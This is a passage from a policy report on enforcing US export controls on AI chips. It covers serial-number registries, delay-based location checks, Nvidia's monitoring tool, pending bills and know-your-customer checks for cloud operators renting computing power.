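Now that BIS licenses some H200s for China, finding one in a Chinese data centre no longer proves that anyone broke the law. An investigator needs the chip's serial number to tell whether it came in under a licence.

### A shared registry

The obvious remedy is a shared list that records each chip's serial number, owner and location. Fist and Grunewald proposed a chip registry in 2023, in an earlier paper for the same think tank.

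A shared list might work as follows. The chip designer enters each chip when it leaves the factory. The server maker records which chips it put into each server and, when it sells the server, the buyer's name and the installation address. The data centre confirms that the server has arrived. Anyone who later sells or moves the server makes a new entry, and the recipient confirms it. An inspector can then draw a sample from one list of every maker's machines. Storage is not an obstacle, because a table of ten million chips would fit on a laptop.

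European pharmacies already do something similar. Since 2019, manufacturers selling prescription medicines in the EU have had to put a unique code on each pack and upload it to a shared system. The pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over and gets an alert if the code is unknown or has already been used. This works because the pharmacist, who is at the end of the chain, has good reason to scan honestly. With AI servers, the customer is at the end of the chain and may have something to hide.

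| Case | What a registry might have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Its purchases from all partners, and a warning to the next seller after June 2025 | Machines moved without an entry |
| The Gigabyte rack | Whatever else the Malaysian customer had bought from other makers | The move to Shanghai, until someone reported the serial number |
| Aperia | Dell, Supermicro and Asus all selling to the same group as the end user | The alleged resale of 917 servers, if nobody recorded it |
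| Company-1 | Little that Supermicro didn't already know | Replicas with matching labels |

In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through local dealers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. Reuters couldn't establish whether the dealers had bought them before the rules tightened in November 2023. A record of the sale date for each serial number could have settled that question in minutes.

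#### Who would hold it

Nvidia has the serial numbers of its chips and influence over server makers. But it earns money from the sales it would be policing, and it has no records of chips that AMD or Google designed. It also sells complete systems in competition with some of those server makers, so Dell, for example, would be giving its customer list to a supplier that is also a rival.

BIS is a better candidate, since it can compel answers and American law restricts what it may disclose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. BIS can now add up one customer's purchases there from the applications of all its suppliers, but it can't do this for Portugal, where sales need no application. The rule also requires data centres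 and exporters to look into their customers' ownership, but each does so separately, so three makers could each trace the Lisbon company's owners without learning about one another.

Foreign governments may not want an American agency to have a map of their data centres. A body that the industry runs jointly, like the one for European medicines, would be easier for them to accept, but it couldn't compel anyone to answer.

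#### The objections

Server makers are most likely to object to a registry on grounds of confidentiality, but it can be designed to reveal little about their sales. A seller needs to see only the total hardware already registered to a buyer or site, not who else supplied the Lisbon company, and perhaps a warning that another seller has refused the customer. These warnings must be handled carefully, because competitors that agree not to serve someone may break antitrust law, and an honest company could be shut out over a rumour. A government agency should decide which refusals to pass on, and customers should be able to challenge them.

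A list of the locations of the world's most valuable chips would also attract thieves and foreign spies. A leak would do less harm if the list gave only the city and the operator's name, and the operator kept the exact address, but this would make inspectors' work somewhat harder.

Millions of chips are already in use, and their owners have no duty to register them. The registry could start with new sales and add old machines when they come in for repair. That would leave a gap for some years, but the gap would matter less each year because AI chips lose value quickly.

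The hardest objection to meet is that a dealer who diverts a rack to Shanghai won't want to record the sale. To encourage registration, server makers could refuse warranty repairs to anyone who isn't the registered owner, and insurers and lenders could check the registry before they insure a machine or accept it as security. But diverters already buy their spare parts elsewhere, and a lender in Shanghai won't check a registry in Washington.

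On balance a registry looks worth having, because it would cost little compared with the hardware and would have exposed Nvidia's undercount at Megaspeed. But it would be only as reliable as the people entering the data. Gigabyte's record of the rack was presumably accurate on the day it shipped, and a registry entry copied from it would have kept listing an address in Malaysia.

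## Checking a chip's location remotely

A rack's chips can provide more recent evidence of its location than any registry entry. Recent AI chips can prove their identity over the internet, and the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification, after the short test messages ("pings") they use to time a connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, sets out how to apply it to AI hardware.

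### Timing a signed reply

The check needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place. It goes like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the chip with that serial number. Because the number was new, nobody can have recorded the reply in advance.
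4. The landmark multiplies the elapsed time by the speed of light and halves the result, because the signal had to go there and back. The chip can't be farther away than that.

Suppose a server maker's records put a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and the maker wants to know that it isn't in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away. Light covers 300,000 km in a second, so the fastest possible round trip between the two cities takes:

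2 × 3,750 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.025 s = 25 ms

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a correctly signed reply from a chip in less than 25 ms, the chip isn't in Shanghai. In practice the margin is wider, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so even a perfectly straight cable to Shanghai would need 37.5 ms for the round trip.

A slower reply doesn't by itself show where the chip is. If it takes 60 ms, the chip may be in Shanghai, or it may be across the street on a congested network. The landmark can repeat the test a hundred times and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add to the minimum time set by distance.

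Shanghai is also an easy case because other parts of China are much closer to Malaysia. A reply that rules out Shanghai may not rule out those parts.

| Fastest reply to Kuala Lumpur | Farthest the chip can be | Shanghai (3,750 km) | Hong Kong (2,500 km) | Hainan, in China's far south (1,900 km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
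| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| 60 ms | 9,000 km | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A chip in a Malaysian data centre should be able to respond to a landmark within 12 ms on a decent connection. One landmark can therefore be enough to show that most honest owners in the country have not sent their chips to China.

Finding where a chip is, rather than just ruling out places, requires several landmarks to time its responses. Each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip is where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that converting delays into distances and combining those distances are both technically difficult. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a paper on locating cloud machines, describes one way to do the conversion, in which landmarks ping one another to work out how delay usually relates to distance.

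Estimating distance from usual network delays gives a smaller area on the map but a weaker guarantee, because a smuggler may have a faster connection than usual. Suppose replies from Shanghai usually take 70 ms, and an auditor accepts anything under 50 ms as proof that a chip is elsewhere. Someone who leases a direct line from Shanghai might get a reply through in 45 ms and pass. The speed of light rules out any reply from Shanghai in under 25 ms, so a limit based on it is safer for enforcement, even though it clears fewer of the chips that are really elsewhere.

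### What can go wrong

The method works only if the key stays inside the chip. If someone copies it, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer for a chip in Shanghai, and the landmark will record a fast, correctly signed reply. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract such keys, and anyone who diverts a chip has that access. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips.

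Without the key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur can only pass the challenge on to Shanghai and wait for the answer, which takes at least 25 ms. A diverter can also attack the landmark, because whoever controls a landmark can fake the measured times (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. If the nearest landmark to a data centre in southern Malaysia were in Tokyo, about 5,300 km away, a reply would take at least 35 ms. Shanghai is much nearer to Tokyo, so the delay could never rule out that the chip was in Shanghai. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

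The chip also has to reply promptly, because the landmark measures signing time and travel time together. A chip that took 20 ms to sign would look as if it might be in Hong Kong. Designers can avoid this by moving the slow part of the signing outside the timed exchange.

A location check also requires the chip to have a network connection and its owner to have a reason to let it respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check can't begin until someone installs and connects the chips, so it would miss any diverted from a warehouse or on a ship. The servers in the Supermicro case allegedly left for China in unmarked boxes without ever running at the declared site.

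When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, the seller can't tell why. The chip may be in a crate or in a server under repair, a firewall may be blocking its traffic, the owner may have uninstalled the software, or the chip may have been smuggled to Shenzhen. If 1% of the 100,000 chips a maker has sold are offline on any given day for ordinary reasons, a stolen rack of 72 wouldn't stand out among those 1,000 chips.

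The pattern of responses over time is more useful. The Lisbon company's 40 servers hold 320 chips. If all of them answered from Porto for six weeks, then stopped within a day of one another and stayed silent for two weeks, the server maker would have good reason to call. It would know about five weeks sooner than an inspector who visited three months after delivery. The maker still wouldn't know where the machines went, but if the contract required the buyer to keep the chips answering or explain why not, it could treat a long silence as a breach without having to prove that first.

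### Other ways to get an answer

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to locating chips in data centres. The signals barely get through a roof full of steel, AI servers have no receiver, and anyone can buy equipment that imitates the signals.

Server makers already receive some evidence of location through telemetry, the data a machine sends about itself. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for example, offer software that detects a failing part and sends a repair request with the server's serial number. The request comes from an internet address, which usually indicates the country. Server makers could compare these addresses with the countries in the sales records without building anything new. If the Gigabyte rack had sent any such message from Shanghai, this comparison could have raised an alarm months before Bloomberg's reporters found the serial numbers.

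But the owner can switch this software off, or route its traffic through Malaysia so that it appears to come from there. Drivers, the software that lets an operating system use the chips, are an even weaker source, because Nvidia lets people download them without giving a serial number. Telemetry will mostly catch careless buyers, or technicians who don't know where the server is supposed to be.

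Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American officials secretly put location trackers in selected AI chip shipments that they thought likely to be diverted. A server maker could do the same with its own crates, but a tracker in the packaging shows only where the packaging went.

For chips that can't respond over a network, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an auditor watch a live video feed while data centre staff carry a camera to whichever rack the auditor names, open it and perform small unscripted tasks, such as holding up a code. The unpredictable requests matter because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

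They also suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Owners would lose little, since about 0.45% of the 1,056 chips at one American supercomputing centre needed replacing each year anyway. The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes less than six hours, so someone who had diverted a single chip could fetch it back in time. Someone who had diverted thousands would have to do this repeatedly, and might struggle to get the right chip out of someone else's data centre at a day's notice.

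Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are less keen on these substitutes. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of them, reports that they tested whether five kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four requirements, while video and mailed-in chips both fell short on security. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. These results depend on what the team assumed about smugglers, but with so many scenarios, it is unlikely that one odd assumption drove them.

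### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia began with an optional tool. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a Reuters story from December 2025, described software that customers could install to monitor their chips. The software would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Those services often identify the correct country but not the correct street.

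The result is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that became generally available in 2026. The owner installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent sends the chips' power use, temperature, workload level and errors to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows the owner a map of its machines. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and can't change the server's settings, and has published its source code so that customers can check.

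The agent can also request a signed report of a chip's identity and configuration, daily or on demand. Signing works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can appear on the map, but without a signature their entries depend on software that the customer controls. The limit doesn't seem to be entirely in the hardware, because Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the delay-based method on H100s.

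Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require foreign cloud operators to run the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already relayed a claim that such operators in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will see the data outside audits.

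The announcement doesn't mention access for server makers or distributors either. For now, a reseller that wants this evidence has to get it from its customer. Owners can download reports from the service, so the server maker could ask the Lisbon company for one every month. The server maker would be wise to ask Nvidia to confirm each report, since a customer that forges leases can also edit a file. A vice-president of the integrator International Computer Concepts told Martin that the company would promise to install the tool if that helped its Malaysian customers get approval for chips.

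Nvidia's announcement gives no accuracy figure. CSET's figure is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. In a published test focused on the United States, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) located internet addresses, not AI chips, to within 100 km over a large part of the area it covered. Either level of accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish the Lisbon company's data centre near Porto from a warehouse across town.

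Hong Kong, where most of the licensed H200s have to stay, is a harder case than Malaysia. The city centre is about 20 miles from the middle of Shenzhen, and some Hong Kong data centres are closer, so a ping-based check couldn't confirm that the chips were still in Hong Kong. Fleet Intelligence also can't request a signature from chips of the H200's generation.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Resellers generally have no such duty now.

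The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must reliably show, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted the product, and it must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law.

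Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would choose the verification mechanism. It could choose on-site audits instead of pings, so the law could come into force without any chip reporting its location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, fairly objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, and that an owner who can predict an audit can prepare for it.

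The bill hadn't become law by early December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in a November interview that Nvidia's own people had responded in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. But less than three weeks later Nvidia was requiring customers to use its own location tool, so it is now hard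 to argue that the idea is infeasible for the newest chips. Nobody has published a test of whether the tool would withstand a determined smuggler.

### Objections to tracking chips

Nvidia has argued most loudly against backdoors (hidden ways into a chip) and kill switches (ways to disable it remotely). According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have" either, because hackers would find them too. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number and nothing in the exchange can switch it off.

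CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, goes further and says that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). That prevents Commerce from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't ban one. Critics also have a point that any new function that handles outside messages gives attackers one more thing to probe, which is a reason to keep the function small and let outsiders examine the code.

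Customers also have reason to worry about privacy. An hourly record of how hard a company's chips are working reveals a good deal about its business, and Nvidia runs its own cloud service. Location verification needs only a signature, a time and a serial number, much less than Fleet Intelligence collects, so a regulator or an industry body could run the landmarks without seeing anyone's workload. Military and other sensitive sites that keep their machines off the internet couldn't use pings, but supporters of the bill say these sites could still be audited in person.

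China has already objected. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking. Sellers have little to lose from Beijing's displeasure over chips that nobody may send to China. But they could lose sales of licensed chips such as the H200, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei could use the tracking to win customers in other countries. CSIS has similar doubts about the bill's effect on foreign trust in American technology. This seems to be the most serious commercial objection, because no technical safeguard can guarantee that a foreign government will trust it.

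Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the Jakarta price, $12.5 million would buy fewer than 300 chips. The estimate leaves out what sellers would spend following up when chips don't respond, which would probably cost more.

An update can add the location check to some chips already in use, but only if the owner installs it, and the owner of a smuggled server never will. Nvidia knows every serial number it has issued, so as more lawful owners enrol, the list of chips that have never been checked will become shorter and more useful for finding smuggled ones. But the list is of limited use if nobody can match the chips to buyers, which is another reason to record sales by serial number.

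### A confirmed address

Even if the keys, the landmarks and the owners can all be trusted, a location check shows the seller only where the machine is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a server in Singapore may be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location is the same either way. Tracking can at least show that a chip is not in a Chinese data centre, so the article goes too far in concluding that it is pointless. But if tracking makes smuggling riskier, renting will look better to anyone the export rules keep from buying chips.

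A landmark server in Jakarta could confirm each night that all 2,304 chips were in Indosat's data centre, but it would not detect INF Tech's engineers logging in from Shanghai.

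## Identifying the customers who rent computing power

INF Tech could rent 2,304 chips in Jakarta without an American licence, but it would have needed a licence to buy even one of them for a data centre anywhere outside the United States. The chips stay in Jakarta, and only commands, data and results travel to and from Shanghai.

### Why renting wasn't an export

In January 2009 BIS gave its opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud operator's customer sends in data and gets back results but never receives the machine, so on this view nobody has exported anything to it. BIS treated software on American servers the same way, so foreigners could use a program remotely if they couldn't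 download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) points out that cloud companies have based their compliance work for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out remote access to a chip doesn't count as exporting it. That understanding applied even to chips inside the United States. In June 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American company Oracle, which would have needed a licence to ship them to Beijing.

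### What counts as "significant" computing power

The interim rule of November 2026 doesn't redefine renting as an export. It works through the hardware instead, by requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The line is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

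989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips, or about 95 eight-chip servers

A Blackwell chip of the kind in Jakarta scores about 40,000, so 300 of them, a little over four racks, reach the line.

| Computing power rented to Chinese companies | Total TPP | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 H200 servers, the size of the Lisbon company's order | 5.1 million | 0.4 times |
| 2,048 H800s, the chips DeepSeek reported for its V3 model | 32 million | 2.7 times |
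| The 32 racks in Jakarta | 92 million | 7.7 times |

The rule therefore covers a rental the size of the cluster that trained V3. It leaves a lot of room for running models, since 94 H200 servers fall below the threshold and each could hold its own copy of Kimi K2 Thinking. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as one if they are networked to share work and copy data as a single whole. Training a model requires that kind of link, but someone running separate copies of a finished model could spread the servers over several unconnected sites.

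Data centres already above the line when the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". Indosat would need one to keep serving INF Tech at the same scale. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable, so an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion can't be sure BIS regards its past rentals as lawful.

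The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. ByteDance and Alibaba run very large ones. The same chips can train a chatbot, so the operator now has to know what a tenant uses them for as well as who owns the tenant.

Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The licence requirement applies when someone exports chips or moves them abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Shanghai company renting computing power in Virginia would still rely on the 2009 opinion.

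### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress could close that gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use of an American item if that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (quoted in Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It wouldn't ban any rental by itself, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

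Latham & Watkins noted that the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress, and as of mid-November only the House had passed it. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote.

The think tank IAPS supports controls on computing power rented through the cloud, because existing controls don't clearly cover it. But in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS objects that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A company that rents out bare servers, or a reseller that never owns a machine, will want to argue that it falls outside whatever wording Congress chooses.

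The November rule has made the bill less urgent but hasn't replaced it. An agency can withdraw an interim rule more easily than Congress can repeal a statute, and a court that gave weight to the 2009 opinion might question BIS's authority to consider who logs in.

### Four rentals

The Jakarta deal is the simplest case because nobody hid the tenant. The only companies between Nvidia and the Chinese user, INF Tech, were Aivres and Indosat, and both knew INF Tech. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That is below the 50% stake at which the suspended affiliates rule would apply.

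In one Malaysian case, the data centre operator seems to have helped disguise the customer. Huang and Lin's Wall Street Journal article also describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases of hard drives. They trained a model in a data centre where their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers, then flew home with the results, including the model's parameters. The employer had first rented through a Singapore subsidiary, but when Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to rent through a Malaysian company instead. The employer then registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

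A routine identity check on that Malaysian company would have found real directors and a real registration, but the data centre knew about the arrangement because it had suggested it.

Small rentals leave fewer traces. In August 2024 Reuters found in Chinese tender documents that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, bought through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. At Amazon's list price of about $98 an hour for an eight-chip H100 server, that would have paid for about 12 days. It isn't clear whether Amazon knew the university was using the account, since its ordinary records would have shown the intermediary's name.

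The largest case, Megaspeed's, also has the longest chain of companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated them in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records that contain agreements with Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit, for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028, along with billions of dollars in refundable deposits (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). The records also include about $300 million of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

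If the two reports concern the same machines, Apex, Megaspeed and Speedmatrix stood between Alibaba and the owner of the building, and YTL's tenant would have been a Malaysian company. YTL denies helping China to obtain the chips and says it follows Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). The New York Times also reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called this "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*).

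| Tenant | Where the chips were | Companies between the tenant and the company housing the chips | Did that company know who the tenant was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | None | Yes |
| The engineers' employer | Malaysia | A local company with an offshore parent | Yes, according to Huang and Lin |
| Shenzhen University | Amazon's cloud | One intermediary | Unclear |
| Alibaba (reported) | Malaysia | Apex, Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Unclear; YTL denies wrongdoing |

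The renting itself was probably lawful in all four cases when it took place, unless it was for weapons or military intelligence, or used hardware that somebody had obtained by lying to the server maker. If the rentals continued today, the three in South-East Asia would probably need licences. The university's account would still fall far below the threshold for needing one.

Malaysia's investment agency is advising every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. Operators can follow that advice quickly and cheaply, and at least one, DayOne, has cut ties with Speedmatrix (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)). But the advice covers only the companies it names, and the engineers' employer needed only a new registration in Kuala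 Lumpur to become a different company on paper.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Much of the later debate stems from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published in October 2023. They asked the US government to make cloud operators identify their largest customers, the way banks identify their customers. They argue mainly that renting out computing power gives a company more control than selling chips. A server maker has little control over a chip after shipping it, while a cloud operator can decide how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any moment.

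The scheme has four parts. The government sets a threshold of computing power, and adjusts it over time, so that only customers who might be developing frontier models face checks. Operators keep records on those customers and report high-risk ones. The government builds a team that can design and enforce the rules with the industry. It persuades other countries to adopt the same scheme, since a barred customer could otherwise go abroad. That last part looks hardest now, because most of the operators in the cases above were in South-East Asia.

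In January 2021, President Donald Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to require identity checks for cloud accounts, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks. Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 also called for reports on foreigners who train large models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that combined the two requirements. It covered American cloud operators, which the regulations call infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, and their foreign resellers.

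Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and certify it every year. Under the programme, the provider would have collected a foreign customer's name, address, email, phone number, means of payment and IP addresses, verified the customer's identity, and identified anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. A provider that learned of a foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity would have had 15 days to report it.

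Biden's order set the interim threshold for such models at 10^26 operations in training. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25, so a foreign company could have trained one like it on American servers without triggering a report. The proposal also wouldn't have covered a purely foreign operator such as Indosat.

Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. His own 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but the department appears never to have finished the rule.

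In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let operators voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports are better than none, but they rely on operators to report paying customers, which the data centre that suggested a Malaysian front would not have done.

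### Checking one tenant

Suppose the Lisbon company is honest after all. It keeps its 40 servers near Porto and rents them out, and a two-year-old company in Dublin asks for 25 of them, or 200 chips, for three months. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a plausible price for H200s, the bill is:

200 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $2.50 = $1,080,000

The Lisbon company starts by checking the Dublin company's registration and the passport of whoever signs the contract. These documents are getting easier to forge. In 2024 the news site 404 Media paid a website $15 for an image of a fake identity document and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's checks. A live video call makes it harder to pass with forged documents, and looking up the company in the Irish register, instead of accepting a copy of the entry, makes it harder still.

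The operator next has to check the tenant's owners, and has to go further than the 2024 proposal. Under the November rule, BIS expects operators to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China. If the Dublin company belongs to a firm in the British Virgin Islands, the operator has to ask who owns that firm, and may have nothing to check the answer against.

Payment details can help a reseller identify a tenant. A bank transfer from an account in the tenant's own name means a bank has already checked the tenant once. A card in someone else's name, cryptocurrency, or a transfer from a trading company in Hong Kong is a reason to ask who is really paying. There may be a good explanation, such as an investor who covers the bills.

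The tenant also has to say what it will use the chips for, and that use should fit the order. If a company with eight employees wants 200 chips to fine-tune a translation model, one of its engineers should be able to explain why it needs so many. The explanation is hard to verify, but an intermediary that knows nothing about machine learning will have trouble giving one.

The operator has to keep monitoring a tenant after giving it access. It can check whether logins come from the expected location, whether the tenant adds many users soon after it starts, and whether the payer changes. A virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, will hide an engineer in Shanghai from a simple check of internet addresses, but the delay in his connection may still show that he is far away. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found a North Korean posing as an American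 IT worker because keystrokes from his company laptop in the United States took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Seattle. Someone was controlling the laptop from much farther away. An operator could look for similar delays in remote sessions, although this would reveal less about a tenant that uploads its work in batches and types very little.

These checks might take one person a day or two for each new tenant, plus an occasional hour afterward. That labor costs little compared with a million-dollar contract, but far more than renting a single chip for an afternoon.

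### When the tenant is itself a reseller

If the Dublin company is a cloud reseller, the Lisbon company has checked the reseller rather than its users. The Lisbon company can refuse to serve resellers, ask for the names of their users, or require the reseller to do the same checks and share the results. The 2024 proposal came closest to the last option. It would have required American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, give the department a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and drop any reseller that wouldn't fix its failings.

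A copy of a reseller's customer identification programme shows only what the reseller intends to do. A better test is to pick ten of the reseller's users at random and ask for their files. Resellers will dislike this because the operator could use the files to steal their customers, so a third party may have to read them instead. Each extra reseller in the chain adds another set of files to obtain.

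AI model developers have already dealt with resellers that don't care who their customers are. These developers sell access to models over the internet rather than renting out chips, but they also need to know who is using their products. Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. According to Anthropic, they got in through commercial proxy services that resell access, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing this traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

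Those figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. The signs were patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. When Anthropic closed one account, the network could open another. Renting 200 chips costs much more than a chatbot account, so nobody will do it 20,000 times. But a similar network could rent single servers in the names of a few dozen companies.

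### Approving the operator in advance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried approving whole data centres. Under its validated end-user programme, a foreign company that passes a review can receive certain American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened the programme to data centres from 2 October 2024, so that exporters could supply AI chips to "preapproved trusted end users".

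An applicant must describe its security and its customers, and accept visits by American officials. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country must also assure the US government that the technology will be safe and secure. In exchange, the operator can plan its growth without waiting for a licence each time, which helps when a building's power arrives on a fixed date but the chips may be late.

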